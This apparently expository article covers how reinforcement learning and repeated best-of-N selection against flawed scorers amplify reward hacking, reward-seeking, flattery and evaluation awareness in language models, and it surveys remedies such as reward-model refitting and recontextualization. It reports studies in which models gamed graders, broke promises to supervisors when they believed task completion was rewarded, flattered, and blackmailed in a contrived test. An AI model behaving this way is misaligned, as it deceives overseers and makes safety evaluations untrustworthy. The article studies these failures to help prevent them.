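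Reinforcement learning on tasks that a model can cheat at may also change its behaviour elsewhere. When narrow training leads to harmful or deceptive behaviour on unrelated tasks, researchers call it *emergent misalignment*. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this effect in November 2025. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites their work as evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour on other prompts.

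*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found a similar effect in open models. One of its most misaligned models was a version of Olmo-7b, whose developers publish its training data and code. In some runs, the prompt mentioned hacking, while in others the model was taught about it beforehand with synthetic documents. The runs with prompts produced the most extreme examples of misalignment, but some of the runs with documents had higher overall rates. Misalignment was more common when the model reasoned openly about the hack.

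These results come from reinforcement learning, and they apply to selected data only to the extent that the data contain hacks. Rejection sampling with a flawed test suite can collect many hacks. Fine-tuning can teach a model to hack even if hacks are only a small fraction of the examples, but it is less certain to cause the wider misalignment.

### Reward-seeking in o3 and Olmo 3

A model may also learn to care about the grader itself, meaning whatever scores its output. Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model will be honest if the grader rewards honesty, which makes it hard to distinguish from a model that is honest for better reasons.

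To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of it on synthetic articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, define the *grader gap* as

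$$\mathrm{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

Each term is the rate at which a copy's output has feature $f$. $G$ is the grader, $D$ is the opposing party, and the subscripts show which of them prefers the feature and which prefers its opposite. If one copy writes list comprehensions 80 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, the grader gap is 50 points.

Researchers applied the method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On questions of coding style, the models increasingly favored the grader's preferences over those of users and developers as training went on. In a second test, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool.

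| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. A test that models recognise as rewarding honesty would therefore have made the late checkpoint look like an improvement.

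Training models to hack also increased the gap. On coding style, it rose from 33 to 86 points for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. It changed far less for a version of Kimi K2.5 that had also learned to hack. This fits the view of Redwood Research, which trained both models, that Kimi had absorbed hacking less deeply.

A model can learn the same preference by imitation if the examples contain it. Højmark and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to make three versions of gpt-oss-120b sycophantic towards users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the party it had learned to please. Because they designed the training to instil sycophancy, the result does not show that ordinary reward-selected responses contain enough of the preference to have this effect.

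The main finding may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on published checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. This is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking, but it doesn't contradict the finding for o3, a different model from a different training run.

The variety of training tasks may explain why o3 and Olmo 3 differ, but nobody has shown that it does. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A trick that works in only one of 20 environments has a small average advantage, whereas working out what the grader checks could help in all 20. In the toy model, this reasoning becomes dominant if training is diverse enough, even if it is very rare at first.

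Other traits did change in Olmo 3. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* discusses how often the model writes that it may be in a test. The rate roughly doubled between two versions that differed only in about three extra weeks of RLVR. It had also jumped during early supervised fine-tuning, so imitation can pass on this trait too.

### Repeated rounds

In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) describes modern practice as many rounds of generating responses, scoring them and training the model.

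In theory, these rounds multiply. After one round of best-of-N, the probability that a response scores no higher than $y$ falls from $F(y)$ to $F(y)^N$. If the policy learns that distribution exactly and the scorer stays the same, a second round raises it to the power $N$ again. After $R$ rounds it is

$$F(y)^{N^R}.$$

Three rounds of best-of-8 are therefore equivalent to one round of best-of-512. As the number of rounds grows, the average score approaches the highest that any of the policy's responses can get, and all variety in the score disappears. A setting of N that is safe for one round can become harmful over several. In Wahi's example with five possible outputs, where the proxy greatly overrates two rare ones, best-of-8 gives these results:

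| Rounds of best-of-8 | Equivalent N | Proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 512 | 0.99 | 0.12 |

Real policies learn only part of each selection, so they move more slowly, but the proxy reward still gives no warning of the decline.

Training a new reward model between rounds breaks this pattern only if its labels contain new information. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if best-of-N winners are paired with independent samples, the reward model that best fits the pairs gives each response a score of $\log w(y)$ plus a constant for the prompt. It therefore ranks responses in the same order as the scorer that picked the winners. If that scorer favours flattery, the new reward model will too, even though the developer trained it on fresh responses.

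Repeated selection also removes rare approaches, even when the scorer's bias against them is mild. Suppose 2 per cent of solutions to the odd-number problem arrange the numbers as a growing square, and the scorer rates them above other solutions only 40 per cent of the time. Each round of best-of-2 then cuts their share by about a fifth. After ten rounds, about one solution in 450 uses the square.

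Hard problems can disappear from the training data in the same way, since sampling finds most of its correct solutions on easy ones. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code* suggests this as one explanation for the surprising result that variety in the written-out reasoning in training data mattered more than keeping only traces with correct answers. This was not the case for data that gave the answer directly.

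Traits can last for many rounds without being selected for. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tracked a trait through ten generations of models in three separate lineages. The transfer was *subliminal*, meaning that a model picks up a trait from another model's output even if the output is unrelated to it. The share of responses that visibly showed the trait fell from 55.6 per cent in the first generation to 21.1 per cent in the tenth, compared with none of 300 responses from the original base model.

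That is an average loss of about a tenth per generation, which even mild selection can outweigh. If flattery lost a tenth of its frequency each time a model learned from the last, a 70 per cent preference for flattery would raise it from 20 to 24 per cent in the first round of best-of-2. Its frequency would eventually level off at about 72 per cent.

The trait was also stronger inside the models than their responses suggested. A probe, which measures a trait from a network's internal activity, still gave a positive reading on every prompt in the tenth generation. At one layer, the reading was 0.575 on a scale where the original teacher scores 1. Counting how often a trait appears in responses may therefore underestimate what the next model could inherit.

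More rounds can also improve a model. In the PRS experiments, models trained with an added preference kept improving for three rounds. The benefit of another round depends on whether the scorer still gives higher scores to the responses people prefer.

### Remedies in training

**Refitting the reward model** works best with responses from the latest search, because those show which of the model's mistakes the search exploits. People compare the high-scoring responses with others, and the developer adds their choices to the reward model's training data. Suppose people prefer a flattering note to a plain one only 40 per cent of the time, and the developer corrects the reward model after the first round of best-of-2. The share of flattering notes then falls from 26 per cent to 23 and then 19 per cent over the next two rounds. Without the correction, it would rise to 34 and then 43 per cent.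 In this example, it takes two rounds with the corrected model to reverse the effect of one round with the uncorrected model, so it's better to correct the model early.

A developer can also make a reward model less sensitive to features such as length before search begins. *RRM* (2024) distinguishes signals that depend on the prompt from artefacts that do not, and adds training pairs to separate them. For example, a developer could pair a plain note about the leaking tap with a long, flattering letter about something else, labelling the note as better. This teaches the reward model that length and flattery are not enough. In the paper's experiments, adding such pairs improved the reward model's accuracy and the policies trained with that model.

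Adding fresh human data in each round limits how far a trait can rise, because the scorer does not influence that part of the training set. Suppose a quarter of the examples in each round are notes written by people, and 10 per cent of those notes are flattering. Flattery then rises to 22, 24 and 26 per cent over three rounds of best-of-2, and eventually levels off at about 38 per cent instead of approaching 100. The human notes reduce the scorer's influence but do not remove it. They also cost money, and they may be worse than the policy's own best responses on other measures.

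**Independent verifiers** can reject responses that a reward model overrates if they check the right property. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* added rewards for reasoning quality to the usual reward for a correct answer. The resulting models were as accurate as those trained with ordinary RLVR, and their reasoning improved. A developer could use the same measures to filter responses, although any measure used for selection can also become a target for optimization.

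A developer can start an audit of the selected set with the covariance formula. The developer labels a trait in all the candidates and in the selected responses, and the difference shows how much selection increases it. With 1,000 prompts, a flattery rate of 26.4 per cent has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the rise from 20 per cent would be easy to detect. This can be done without a training run, but the developer has to know which traits to look for.

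A counterfactual test can find responses that depend on a specific flaw. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) counts a response as a hack if it earns the reward while a loophole exists but fails once the loophole is gone. For example, if a maths prompt leaks the answer as a hint, the test replaces the hint with a wrong one and checks whether the model still succeeds. For the landlord notes, a developer could delete the compliments and score each note again. A large fall in a note's score would show that the compliments had helped get the note selected.

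Removing suspicious examples may not remove the trait. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) examines traits that Google's Gemini acquired during supervised fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. Filtering the training data often worked surprisingly poorly. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the responses removed both traits, but dropping those prompts did not. The traits came largely from the model that had written the training responses. In self-training, that model is an earlier version of the policy, so removing every visibly flattering note might not remove the tendency to flatter.

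Tracing a trait to particular examples may allow more precise repairs. In September 2026, Ai2, which develops Olmo, described how the company Goodfire had used Ai2's open training data to predict changes in a model's behaviour, trace unwanted behaviour to individual preference examples, and test fixes that kept the wider gains in capability. Most developers could do the same with their own data, but outsiders can do it only if a developer publishes the data.

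**Changing the prompt** between generation and training can reduce unwanted transmission. Azarbal describes a method for reinforcement learning called recontextualization, in which the model generates responses under a prompt that discourages bad behaviour, then trains on them under a prompt that is more tolerant of it. This reverses the procedure that turned a model into a hacker by training it on honest answers. A related method, inoculation prompting, uses a training prompt that permits the unwanted behaviour, so the model is less likely to learn it as a violation of instructions. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable generalisation.

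The developer also has to test the trained model, because a clean dataset can still produce a model with an unwanted trait. Lambert's comparison between a copy trained on high-scoring responses and one trained on random responses can help show where any flattery comes from. If the copy trained on high-scoring responses flatters more than the other, selection is the likely cause. If both copies flatter more than the original policy did, the increase comes from training on the policy's own output, and a better reward model won't fix it.
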